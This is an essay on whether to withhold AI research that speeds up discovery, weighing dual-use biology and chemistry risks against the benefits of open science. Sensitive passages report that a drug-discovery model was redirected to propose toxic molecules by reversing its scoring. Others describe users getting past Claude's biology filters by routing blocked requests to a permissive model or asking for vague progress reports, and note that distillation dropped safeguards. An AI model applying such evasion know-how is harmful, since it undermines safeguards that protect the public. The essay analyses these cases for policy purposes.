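# Withholding AI Research That Speeds Up Scientific Discovery

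## What discovery research is, and what can be kept back

Discovery research is work on AI systems or methods that find new scientific results, or find them faster. The term also covers what those systems produce, such as a protein, a proof, or a list of stars that may have planets. Universities, non-profit institutes and companies all do it. Some deliberately withhold part of what they learn from the public, and one reason they give is that faster discovery also helps people who mean harm. Withholding also protects a company's products, so outsiders have trouble telling whether its reason is safety or commercial advantage.

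The research is older than today's language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts its history in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, formed hypotheses and chose and carried out the experiments to test them. King counts it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. DENDRAL and Adam each worked in one narrow field, but some current systems work across many, and much of the present worry comes from that breadth.

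### Four kinds of system

King sorts current systems by how much of the scientific process they automate. Sorting them by what they do for the person who has them is more useful for deciding what to publish. This gives four kinds: design tools, programs that extract patterns from data, agents that plan and run research, and general models that people use for research.

Biological and chemical design tools propose new things to make. A biological design tool is an AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Evo 2, from researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute (a Californian non-profit), predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. It was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from more than 128,000 species, according to Info Data's *Un anno di Evo 2* (2026). In August 2026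 *Science* published a study in which the team used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Ozkan's *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (2026) reported that the team synthesised nearly 300 of these genomes and obtained 16 new phages. A mixture of the 16 quickly overcame resistance in *E. coli* that the natural phage could no longer kill, according to Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026).

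About one design in eighteen worked, and the genome was very small, with fewer than 6,000 base pairs compared with 3 billion in the human genome. As of March 2026, Info Data noted, Evo 2 could not yet write a complete genome that would run a living cell. Someone also has to make and test a virus designed on a computer before the design has any practical use. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* makes this point about AI-generated designs in general.

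Pattern-extraction programs search data that people have already collected. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency built one called AnomalyMatch and ran it over about 100 million small image cutouts from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. In two days they found about 1,300 unusual objects, 800 of which nobody had spotted before, according to Live Science's *Hundreds of new 'anomalies' in Hubble data defy explanation*. Several dozen fitted no existing class of object. The agency announced the finds in January 2026.

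Agents go further and take on a sequence of research tasks. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical division of labour among several agents: one proposes models, another looks for inconsistencies, another tests predictions against data, and a controller coordinates them. Its example, Denario, searches the literature, writes and runs code, analyses data and revises hypotheses. In one demonstration, researchers asked Denario to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of "ghosts" (unphysical solutions that make a theory unstable), and it found them without further help. Some of the people who report this also built Denario, and they call the demonstration controlled, so it is weaker evidence of how well the system would handle open problems that nobody has set up in advance.

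Two amateur astronomers used OpenAI's general models, the systems that the public uses for writing and programming, to look for planets around other stars. Kevin Bond, an engineer at OpenAI, had the company's coding agent Codex combine several published search methods into one program, which looked for the regular dips in brightness that a planet causes when it crosses its star. The program flagged more than 200 signals among about 100,000 stars. Ten of them came from planets that astronomers had already confirmed, which suggested to Bond that the program was picking out the right kind of signal. An astronomer at the SETI Institute independently repeated the search and found the two signals that Bond had singled out. Ethan Byrd, the founder of an email start-up, used the model Astra to search about 19 million stars and had 49 candidates after a first pass. None of the new candidates from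 either search is yet a confirmed planet. This account comes from OpenAI's own blog, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星”* (2026).

Neither man needed a system made for astronomy, which is one reason to consider general models separately from design tools when thinking about misuse. Sandbrink (2023) made this distinction for biology in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, arguing that language models might supply dual-use information and so remove some of the barriers that past biological weapons programmes faced. Evo 2, a design tool, is harder to use, since the phage team needed a purpose-built procedure to cut thousands of candidate genomes down to a few hundred, then expensive DNA synthesis and a laboratory.

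### Dual-use, and two different sources of danger

A thing is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes the concern in biology that someone might use a tool intended for beneficial work to help design an agent that spreads from person to person. Almost any tool is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone is little help in deciding what to withhold. It matters more whether the danger lies in a single finding or in the ability to make findings.

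A specific hazard is a single result that is dangerous in itself, such as a toxic molecule or an attack on a cipher. An editor can identify it, consider who would want it, and remove it from the paper. A general speed-up is an advance that makes many kinds of discovery faster. Jimenez and colleagues argue that AI agents speed up several stages of research at once by shortening the literature search, writing analysis code almost instantly and running numerical experiments. They add that agents can improve the design of the next experiment even where laboratory work remains the slow step. A paper on such a system may contain nothing dangerous in itself, and any harm would come from results that nobody has found yet.

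A single system can both speed up research and produce a specific hazard. Evo 2 speeds up much of biology, but if someone obtained the sequence of a dangerous virus from a tool of this sort, that sequence would be a specific hazard. In a similar case in chemistry, a drug-discovery company described in 2022 how it had used its own model to design toxic molecules.

Existing review procedures suit a specific hazard better than a general speed-up. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that reviewers have mostly judged worrying biology case by case, because a broad threshold is hard to set. Reviewers can hardly predict how a design will perform in the laboratory or how a malicious person might use it. Prediction is even harder for a general speed-up, because there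 is no particular design to examine.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for such dangers in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside false information, though it can do harm too. Three of the types in his long typology matter for discovery research.

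A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that a demonstration alone can be enough, because someone is more likely to try to repeat a result, and to succeed, once people know it is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. A person looking for ways to do harm faces a vast number of options, and a publication that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search.

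Attention hazards complicate secrecy. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. At the National Academies workshop, Steinn Sigurðsson described a similar problem from his experience with a large online archive of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). When the archive removes or alters a paper, people ask why, so it may sometimes be safer to leave the paper alone.

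Bostrom's categories describe how information might do harm. He says he does not try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits. Showing that a paper carries an idea hazard is therefore not enough to show that its authors should withhold it.

### The layers of disclosure

Discovery research has separable parts, so a group can usually publish some and withhold others. In an invented example, a group trains a program on the records of 40,000 past experiments, and the program proposes 50 new catalysts for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. The group makes all 50, and 12 beat the best catalyst in use.

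| Layer | What the group would publish | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| That it works | One sentence: a program has found better catalysts | Knowledge that such a search can succeed, and a reason to spend money on one |
| Results | The recipes and test scores of the 12 catalysts | Twelve catalysts to make and use, but no way to a thirteenth except by guessing what the 12 have in common |
| Idea | The insight behind the program, for instance that it should learn from failed experiments as well as successful ones | A direction, from which a skilled group can work out the rest |
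| Method | The design of the model, the training steps and the rule for choosing candidates | Enough to rebuild the program, given data, computing power and time |
| Code | The software that carries out the method | Most of the rebuilding done, including small choices that a written method leaves out; the reader still needs data and a training run |
| Data | The records of the 40,000 experiments | Material for training a rival program, or for checking the group's claims |
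| Trained model | The file of numbers that training produced | New catalysts on request, even for a reader who does not understand the method |

Which of these layers is most dangerous depends on the risk in question. If one of the 12 catalysts posed a specific hazard, its recipe would be the part to withhold, though a published model might well propose the same recipe again to anyone who asked. If the worry were a general speed-up in discovery, the trained model would be the part to withhold, even if all 12 recipes were harmless.

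The layers are also hard to keep separate. A chemist who studies the 12 recipes may guess the idea behind them. At the National Academies workshop, Lynda Stuart, of the Fund for Science and Technology, raised the option of releasing a model while withholding certain data, but objected that this makes the model less useful for good purposes such as countermeasures, and that a determined attacker could retrain it on a different dataset. The workshop also covered code repositories, data portals, conference talks, blogs and social media as ways of disseminating research, so a group that keeps its code out of a journal can still give the idea away in a talk.

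The trained model deserves particular care because its makers cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it to their own computers. Evo 2 is free to download, and Info Data reports more than 88,000 downloads in twelve months, along with over 8 million requests through an API. API requests go to a copy of the model on its operator's machines, so the operator can refuse a request or cut off a user. This control allows tiered access, in which only people who pass stricter checks receive the more sensitive material.

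### Why scientists publish by default

Withholding research goes against a long habit of openness. Bostrom observes that almost nobody defends ignorance in general, although people accept withholding information in many particular cases, such as to protect national security or keep juries impartial. The presumption in favour of openness is especially strong in science, and researchers have practical reasons for it.

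Scientists publish partly to get credit for their discoveries. Jimenez and colleagues trace the modern journal to 1665, when Henry Oldenburg founded the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, giving scientists a formal way to communicate discoveries and establish who made them first. A scientist who keeps a result back may lose credit to the next person who publishes it. Companies depend much less on credit and may earn more by keeping a result secret.

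Publication also lets others find mistakes, though this can take a long time. Feilim Mac Gabhann, of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, told the workshop that openness is a core tenet of computational science and that 98 percent of published studies come with their code. Sigurðsson described a calculation that astronomers had applied to a large dataset. Because the original work was available, others could redo and correct it, but they did so only decades later, when cheaper computing had made a hard problem trivial.

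Other people also build on published work. *Unearthing the Hidden Universe* (Chandra X-ray Observatory, 2026) explains that scientists can use new AI tools to re-examine 27 years of observations from NASA's Chandra X-ray telescope because the archive is open. AnomalyMatch ran on archived Hubble images, and Bond's planet search used both public data from the Kepler telescope and search methods that astronomers had published. Some of the systems that now speed up discovery would have had little to work on if earlier researchers had not shared their data and methods.

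Journals sometimes allow authors to hold back data or code. Valda Vinson of *Science* listed three reasons authors give for asking. Editors often reject claims of intellectual property. They accept privacy as a reason, whether the data are a patient's records or the location of an endangered species, though authors may then have to remove names or places. Editors handle biosecurity cases one at a time and consult outside experts on borderline ones, and Vinson said that journals have no good general solution.

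Openness is still the default, even for a tool that could obviously be misused. Brian Hie, who led the work on Evo 2 at Stanford, accepts that bad actors could use modified versions of it. He released it anyway because he argues that open availability speeds up research, and that existing pathogens are the greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce than anything an AI might design. His comparison holds as long as AI-designed pathogens remain harder to obtain and produce. If that changes, copies of the model that people have already downloaded will still be in circulation.

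Hie's group released the trained model to everyone, permanently and on its own judgement. Another group with a discovery system could choose differently. It would have to decide which layers to withhold, from whom, for how long, and whether it should make those decisions itself.

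## The argument that faster discovery helps bad actors too

The safety case for withholding a discovery method is a short chain of claims:

1. The method speeds up many kinds of discovery.
2. Some of those discoveries would enable serious harm.
3. Publication gives the method to people who would look for the harmful ones.
4. Nobody else can prevent or undo the harm in time.
5. So the group that has the method should withhold at least some of the details.

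The conclusion is modest, since a group could accept it and still announce that its method works or publish every harmless result. The conclusion also depends on a comparison that the premises leave out, because withholding a method delays its benefits, which may be larger than the harm. If any of the four premises is false, the argument fails regardless of that comparison, and the evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

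### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The best-known demonstration comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina firm that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, then decided to try the misuse themselves on their own software, MegaSyn.

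MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them, normally adding points for a predicted effect on a disease and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. Urbina's team reversed the toxicity penalty, so that molecules predicted to be more toxic scored higher, and ran the program on a 2015 Mac. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, although the team had not given the program their structures. Many others were new and predicted to be more toxic than a well-known nerve agent.

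The team did not narrow down the list, and it neither made nor tested any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought the team was right to stop there. He said that once the researchers could show the threat was real, they had an obligation not to push it further. The researchers published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed the White House, but kept the details of the procedure out of print, though the journal's reviewers could see them.

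Nobody knows whether the new molecules are as poisonous as the program predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, notes that the team showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, with little more than a change of sign, and how much the search then turns up, but not that the molecules work. Withholding the details kept less skilled readers from simply repeating the run. It could give only limited protection, though, because the commentary made public the idea of reversing the score, and the data were open to everyone.

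### How many kinds of discovery one method speeds up

MegaSyn used the same method to search for medicines and poisons, and some biological models can also be used for both good and harm. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) points out that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at infecting cells. Such models increasingly predict results that once took trial and error in the laboratory, including experiments on animals. This saves time for anyone who has the model, including people who want to cause harm.

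Other systems have much narrower uses. AnomalyMatch, the program that searched the Hubble archive, is of no use to someone who wants to poison people. A group that builds a tool like this can publish with little worry, unless its paper also describes a search technique that works equally well on other data. General language models can be used in many fields, and so can the research agents that run on them.

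### Wider access and a worse worst case

Most discoveries endanger nobody. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) calls biological research "on balance immensely beneficial" and recommends that evaluators look first for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. Sandbrink ranks the risk from biology above that from chemistry for the same reason. A poison harms only the people exposed to it, while a pathogen can spread by itself, so an AI-designed poison would raise the worst case much less than an AI-designed pathogen could.

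Sandbrink's main point is that language models and biological design tools add to the danger in different ways. Language models bring existing knowledge within reach of more people. Past weapons programmes often failed because they lacked that knowledge. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a specialist in food production who tried to learn about anthrax as he went along. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had a virologist with a doctorate in charge of its biological work. He failed with anthrax too, most likely because he lacked the practical skill that written protocols leave out. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant that could answer questions and troubleshoot experiments might have got him further.

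Secrecy also made it hard for the Soviet and Iraqi programmes to coordinate large teams and pass knowledge between them. If AI systems come to direct laboratory robots, a small group could do work that once took a large one, and small groups are easier to hide.

Biological design tools increase the harm that a worst-case attack could do. They help skilled people make things not found in nature, possibly including a pathogen that is both deadlier and more contagious than natural ones. Governments might also want such weapons more than earlier ones. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. That objection would be weaker for a weapon whose effects were easier to predict and direct. Language models could add to the danger by teaching less skilled people to use design tools.

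The distinction affects what withholding can achieve. In 2023 a few companies built the strongest language models and mostly ran them on their own machines, where they could refuse some requests. The less skilled people these models would help most are also the least able to get around a refusal. Design tools came from many academic groups as well as companies, usually as open-source software. The people who could do the most damage with these tools have the skill or contacts to obtain them even if they were withheld. For design tools, Sandbrink therefore relies more on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and on intelligence and police work. When he wrote, the tools could design only proteins with fairly simple functions. The Evo 2 team has since designed phage genomes, which go well beyond that.

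### Who would use a published method

Very few people want to start a pandemic, and Sandbrink calls an attack with a pathogen built for maximum harm a low-probability scenario. A published method is available to those few people too, but it helps them only if they can use it and could not have got it another way. A beginner may be unable to use a paper on genome design, and a state laboratory can probably develop the method itself or hire someone who knows it. Withholding mainly affects people between these extremes, who have scientific training but would not invent a new method on their own, such as Aum Shinrikyo's virologist.

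Publication may also lead bad actors to pursue weapons they would otherwise have neglected. Al-Qaeda became interested in chemical and biological weapons after the Tokyo attack, but according to Sandbrink, it made a serious attempt at anthrax only after the American government had commented on the risks of bioterrorism. The comments did not explain how to make a weapon, but they drew attention to a promising kind, which is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

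### Why equal access can have unequal effects

Publication also gives the method to the people who make vaccines, repair software and investigate crimes. They outnumber attackers, have better laboratories and more money, and do not need to hide, so equal access might seem to favour them.

Attackers have a great advantage because they may need to succeed only once. Urbina's team wrote that "it only takes one bad apple" to cause actual harm, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups independently attempt an attack and each has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If a published method doubles each group's chance to 2 percent, the chance of at least one success rises to about 87 percent.

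Defenders can reverse this. If they use the same method to stop three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, each group's chance drops to 0.5 percent and the overall chance to about 39 percent, which is lower than before publication. But defenders need time. A vaccine has to be designed, trialled, manufactured and distributed. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against lists of known dangerous sequences, so they would need new screening methods to recognise a design that resembles nothing on those lists. Until the defences are in place, the overall chance stays near 87 percent.

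Computer security offers a recent example of attackers adapting quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, describes a hacking operation that the company links to Russian state espionage. The hackers' AI agents tested their malicious software against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing new ways to detect their tools, but Anthropic now thinks capable attackers can, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can introduce them. The example involves only one group, and Anthropic says it disrupted the operation.

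Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most of the work was ordinary civilian science, which is encouraging because Anthropic had picked the sample out for suspicion.

Whether faster discovery helps attackers or defenders more depends on the kind of harm. The claim that defenders cannot act in time is most plausible for contagious pathogens, which keep spreading while defenders work. Poison used in an attack does not multiply while doctors treat the victims and police look for the culprit.

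### The objection that ideas are not the bottleneck

Some sceptics deny that attackers are short of discoveries. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought it premature to regulate drug-discovery software before anyone had shown that it could readily lead to a weapon. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, the cancer researcher Chris Bassil expects the hurdles that slow new drugs to hold up new poisons as well. A new drug has to be stable, and its makers need raw materials, a factory and the approval of regulators, which partly explains why AI has not yet produced miracle cures.

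Someone who wants to kill people also doesn't need a new weapon. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which chemists had known about for decades, and some of the 40,000 molecules MegaSyn proposed were existing weapons. Brian Hie made a similar comparison when he defended the release of Evo 2.

Other people think this objection underrates what design software does. According to an article in Lawfare, making the molecules is not trivial, but the whole purpose of AI drug design is to lead chemists towards molecules they can readily make. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that the speed with which a program lists candidates could shorten the path to a weapon. Sandbrink accepts that large-scale production and delivery are a serious obstacle with anthrax and toxins, but he expects them to matter less for a contagious agent because it multiplies and spreads without help.

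The objection also implies that, if deadly agents are already known and attacks are still rare, people must lack the practical skill, materials, organisation or desire to attack. A paper that offered more ideas would then add little to the danger, but an AI system that supplied the missing skill could add a great deal. Experimenters can test whether current systems supply it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

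*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run between June and August 2025. The researchers brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task they had a goal and an inventory of materials, some irrelevant, but no protocol. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

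The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks in the process. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), and they did so about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

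Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Transcripts of the participants' chats suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Two in five of the AI users never uploaded a picture, so the models could not see their work.

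The trial supports the sceptics, though less strongly than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was also easier than a real attempt in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Most importantly, the participants were beginners repeating known procedures, so the trial is evidence about Sandbrink's worry that language models widen access, but not about what a skilled person could do with a design tool.

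### Newer models and trained scientists

The models in the trial came out in mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, and mention that newer tools, such as Biomni Lab, make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a weak point in the trial.

Anthropic's tests found that 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, which the trial's participants could use, were well below the point of meaningfully helping a skilled person with dangerous biology. The company says it can no longer give this assurance about its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5 as a precaution. Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger does not show that it exists. Repeating the trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as beginners, would provide much better evidence.

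Anthropic's report also describes five cases of people using Claude for biology that might support weapons work. The report came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In the first case, a reseller gave hidden access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work at a military research institute on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The reseller had built a system that sent such requests to a competitor's more permissive model, and the reseller regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

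In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to weaker ones, which Anthropic judged to have given limited, mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's entire grant application on a gene that helps poxviruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed this because the application was about weakening the virus, although someone could use the same knowledge to strengthen one.

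The last two researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, largely without interference. One was looking for painkillers and other medicines, but their collection of venom molecules could also have led to paralysing agents. The other told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and says it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Some users may not know the purpose of the work. Most of the thousands of scientists who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Susan Monarez, who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, warned that AI could "let bad actors hide in plain sight", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to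 build biological weapons*. In the same article, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called for limiting the strongest biological tools to trusted researchers.

The cases partly answer the bottleneck objection. The novices in the trial lacked laboratory skill, but working scientists already have it, and some of these scientists appeared to have dangerous viruses to work with. They wanted help with planning, analysis and writing, which language models do well. But the evidence of harm is thin. Anthropic says the cases do not show an imminent threat, and because it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, outsiders cannot check its interpretation. The scientists were also seeking access to a model rather than a published method, though people who take this much trouble to reach Claude would presumably read a useful paper too.

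### Research that speeds up AI research

A better way of training AI systems can speed up work in every field that uses them, including harmful work. In its broadest form, the argument is therefore that AI researchers should stop publishing work that makes AI systems more capable, even if it has nothing to do with pathogens, poisons or ciphers.

Some evidence suggests that general ability carries over to dangerous subjects. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI laboratories of sending Claude millions of requests through fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. In Anthropic's research, distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either subject. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the new model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors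 from copying its products, so independent researchers would need to confirm this result before it could count as strong evidence.

Distillation also shows a weakness in the proposal to stop publishing. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It says Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen models and used Claude to help develop new ones. If a company keeps its papers to itself but sells access to the finished model, competitors can still learn a good deal from the model's answers.

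Another objection is that the same argument would apply to faster chips, better statistics and cheaper computing. These also speed up discovery of every kind, yet hardly anyone thinks their inventors should have kept them secret. Anyone who wants to treat AI research differently has to explain how it differs. One possible answer is that AI can supply some of the skill that attackers lack, as well as faster calculation. The trial with novices gives that answer only weak support, at least for the models of 2025.

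The path from publication to harm is also longer than it is for a design tool. Someone has to turn the research into a better AI system, the system has to contribute to a dangerous discovery, and someone has to use that discovery to make a weapon and then deploy it. Any of these steps may fail. But a general advance opens many such paths, so a small chance of harm on each could still add up.

Secrecy would also not stop the speed-up, because the company that made the advance would go on using it and would sell the results to its customers and to anyone who reached its models through a reseller. Those who lost access would include academics and independent testers, who need to understand new systems to find their dangers. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the trial by Hong and colleagues before approving it. A general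 ban on publication would rule out that kind of judgement.

A narrower rule would withhold AI research only when it directly improves a dangerous ability. It would cover a method for training models to predict which changes make a virus more contagious, but not a way to make chips use less electricity. A method that improves general reasoning is much harder to classify. If Anthropic is right about distillation, such a method could help people do dangerous biology even if the paper describing it never mentioned viruses.

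## Weighing the gains of faster science against the added danger

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) expresses the gains and dangers of faster science in the same units. Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, which funds efforts to speed up science, wanted to know whether such efforts could do more harm than good.

He compared a world where science goes on as usual with one where it stops everywhere for a year and then resumes. The pause leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy. It also delays by a year what he calls the time of perils, when small groups or even individuals can engineer viruses deadlier than anything in nature. If total well-being is higher in the world with the pause, faster science does net harm.

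Several of Clancy's assumptions favour the pause. He assumes that the danger begins in 15 years and spreads around the world within months. The benefits take 74 years, about 20 for a finding to become technology in a rich country and another 54 for that technology to reach the average person. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year of a change so large that past trends no longer predict the future, such as an AI-driven economic explosion. He counts the benefits only if no such change happens before they arrive, and the chance of that is about 22 percent.

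### A break-even calculation

Clancy introduces the full model with a simpler case. A parent knows that their child will be born just as the time of perils begins, and can postpone that time by pausing science for a year. Clancy asks how great the danger must be for the pause to be worth it.

Let *d* be the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils, and *U* the well-being of a whole life. One more year of danger costs the child *dU* on average. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, which costs another *dU*. The total cost is 2*dU*. Because the benefits of science are slow to arrive, only the grandchild receives them, in two forms:

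- Income: a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 percent in every later year. Well-being rises with the logarithm of income, on a scale where a healthy year at today's income is worth 2. The logarithm of 1.0025 is about 0.0025, so the gain is 0.0025 ÷ 2, or 0.125 percent.
- Health: world life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56 percent of that rise, about 0.19 years, which adds 0.261 percent to a lifetime.

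The harms and benefits are equal when 2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%, so *d* is about 0.19%. If the time of perils raises everyone's yearly chance of dying by less than that, the family is better off without the pause.

The two versions of the full model give somewhat lower break-even figures. TheFIGURE is 0.1545 percent in the version where a pause permanently slows population growth, and 0.1315 percent in a more realistic version where the number of births stays constant and medical gains gradually run out. At today's population, 0.1315 percent means about 10.6 million extra deaths in each year that the danger lasts, close to the estimated toll of covid-19 in 2021.

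### What the forecasters expected

Clancy estimated the size of the danger using a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. He drew on up to 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record in short-term forecasting, and 14 biosecurity specialists. The two groups debated before giving their final answers. The organisers did not ask for *d* directly, so he worked it out from answers about how likely engineered pandemics were and how many people they would kill.

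| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Extra chance of dying per year in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Good done by a dollar of science, relative to a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Yearly chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |

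The third row comes from the more realistic version of the model and leaves out extinction. Without a time of perils, the multiple would be 69. The specialists' forecast implies about 3 million extra deaths a year, which is terrible but less than a third of the break-even level. The superforecasters' forecast implies about 170,000. The result hardly changes if the danger starts next year instead of in 15 years.

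On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Clancy estimated that about $360 billion is spent on science each year and that each dollar produces about $70 in social value. On those figures, secrecy that made science 1 percent less productive would cost society about $250 billion a year.

### A small chance of losing everything

A year of science can change from a net gain to a net loss once Clancy includes the chance that an engineered pathogen ends civilisation. His figures imply that the year is worth about 0.022 years (eight days) of the whole world's present well-being, after subtracting the deaths that the specialists expect. Suppose the long-run future is worth *N* years of present well-being. One more year of danger brings a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing that future, an average loss of *N* ÷ 4,375 years. This loss exceeds the eight-day gain when *N* is above roughly 95.

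Under the specialists' forecast, anyone who values humanity's future at more than about a century of the world as it is now should prefer the pause. In the simpler version of the model, that threshold is 472 years. Under the superforecasters' forecast, it is between about 19,000 and 91,000 years.

Economists often give less weight to each later year, so the choice of discount rate also matters. In the more realistic version, if the future resembles the present but incomes grow by 1 percent a year, a pause is worthwhile under the specialists' forecast at any discount rate below about 1.4 percent. US government guidance from 2023 recommends 1.1 percent for the most distant effects. Under the superforecasters' forecast, a pause is worthwhile only at rates below about 0.05 percent. Someone who thinks humanity might one day settle the galaxy could favour a pause at far lower levels of risk, because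 even a tiny chance of so many future lives would outweigh everything else.

Whether faster science is worth the added danger depends mainly on the chance of extinction, which the specialists put 143 times higher than the superforecasters did. Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right, with odds of about three to one. Among them, those who best predicted other participants' answers put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the worst predictors put it at 7 percent. Participants who worried most about AI also rated a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, more than ten times as likely as the least worried did, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an earlier study, experts' forecasts implied between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, but apparently only one took place.

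All of this evidence is weak. Someone can be good at guessing other people's opinions about extinction without knowing how likely extinction is, and a count of past attacks is a poor guide to something that has never happened. The tournament also ended in November 2022, before any of the language models used in the trial with novices existed.

Waiting a century for more data would barely help anyone decide which group was right either, because humanity would probably survive in both cases. Its chance of surviving a century of danger would be about 98 percent at the specialists' level of risk and 99.98 percent at the superforecasters'.

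### Two ways a pause could fail

A pause in basic biology could also come too late. The discoveries needed to engineer a pandemic may already be published, and bad actors may lack only AI good enough to help them use those discoveries. Clancy gives this about an even chance if the specialists are right about the danger. In this scenario, a pause would lead to deaths without preventing a pandemic. The case for withholding some AI methods would be stronger, because bad actors would still need the AI.

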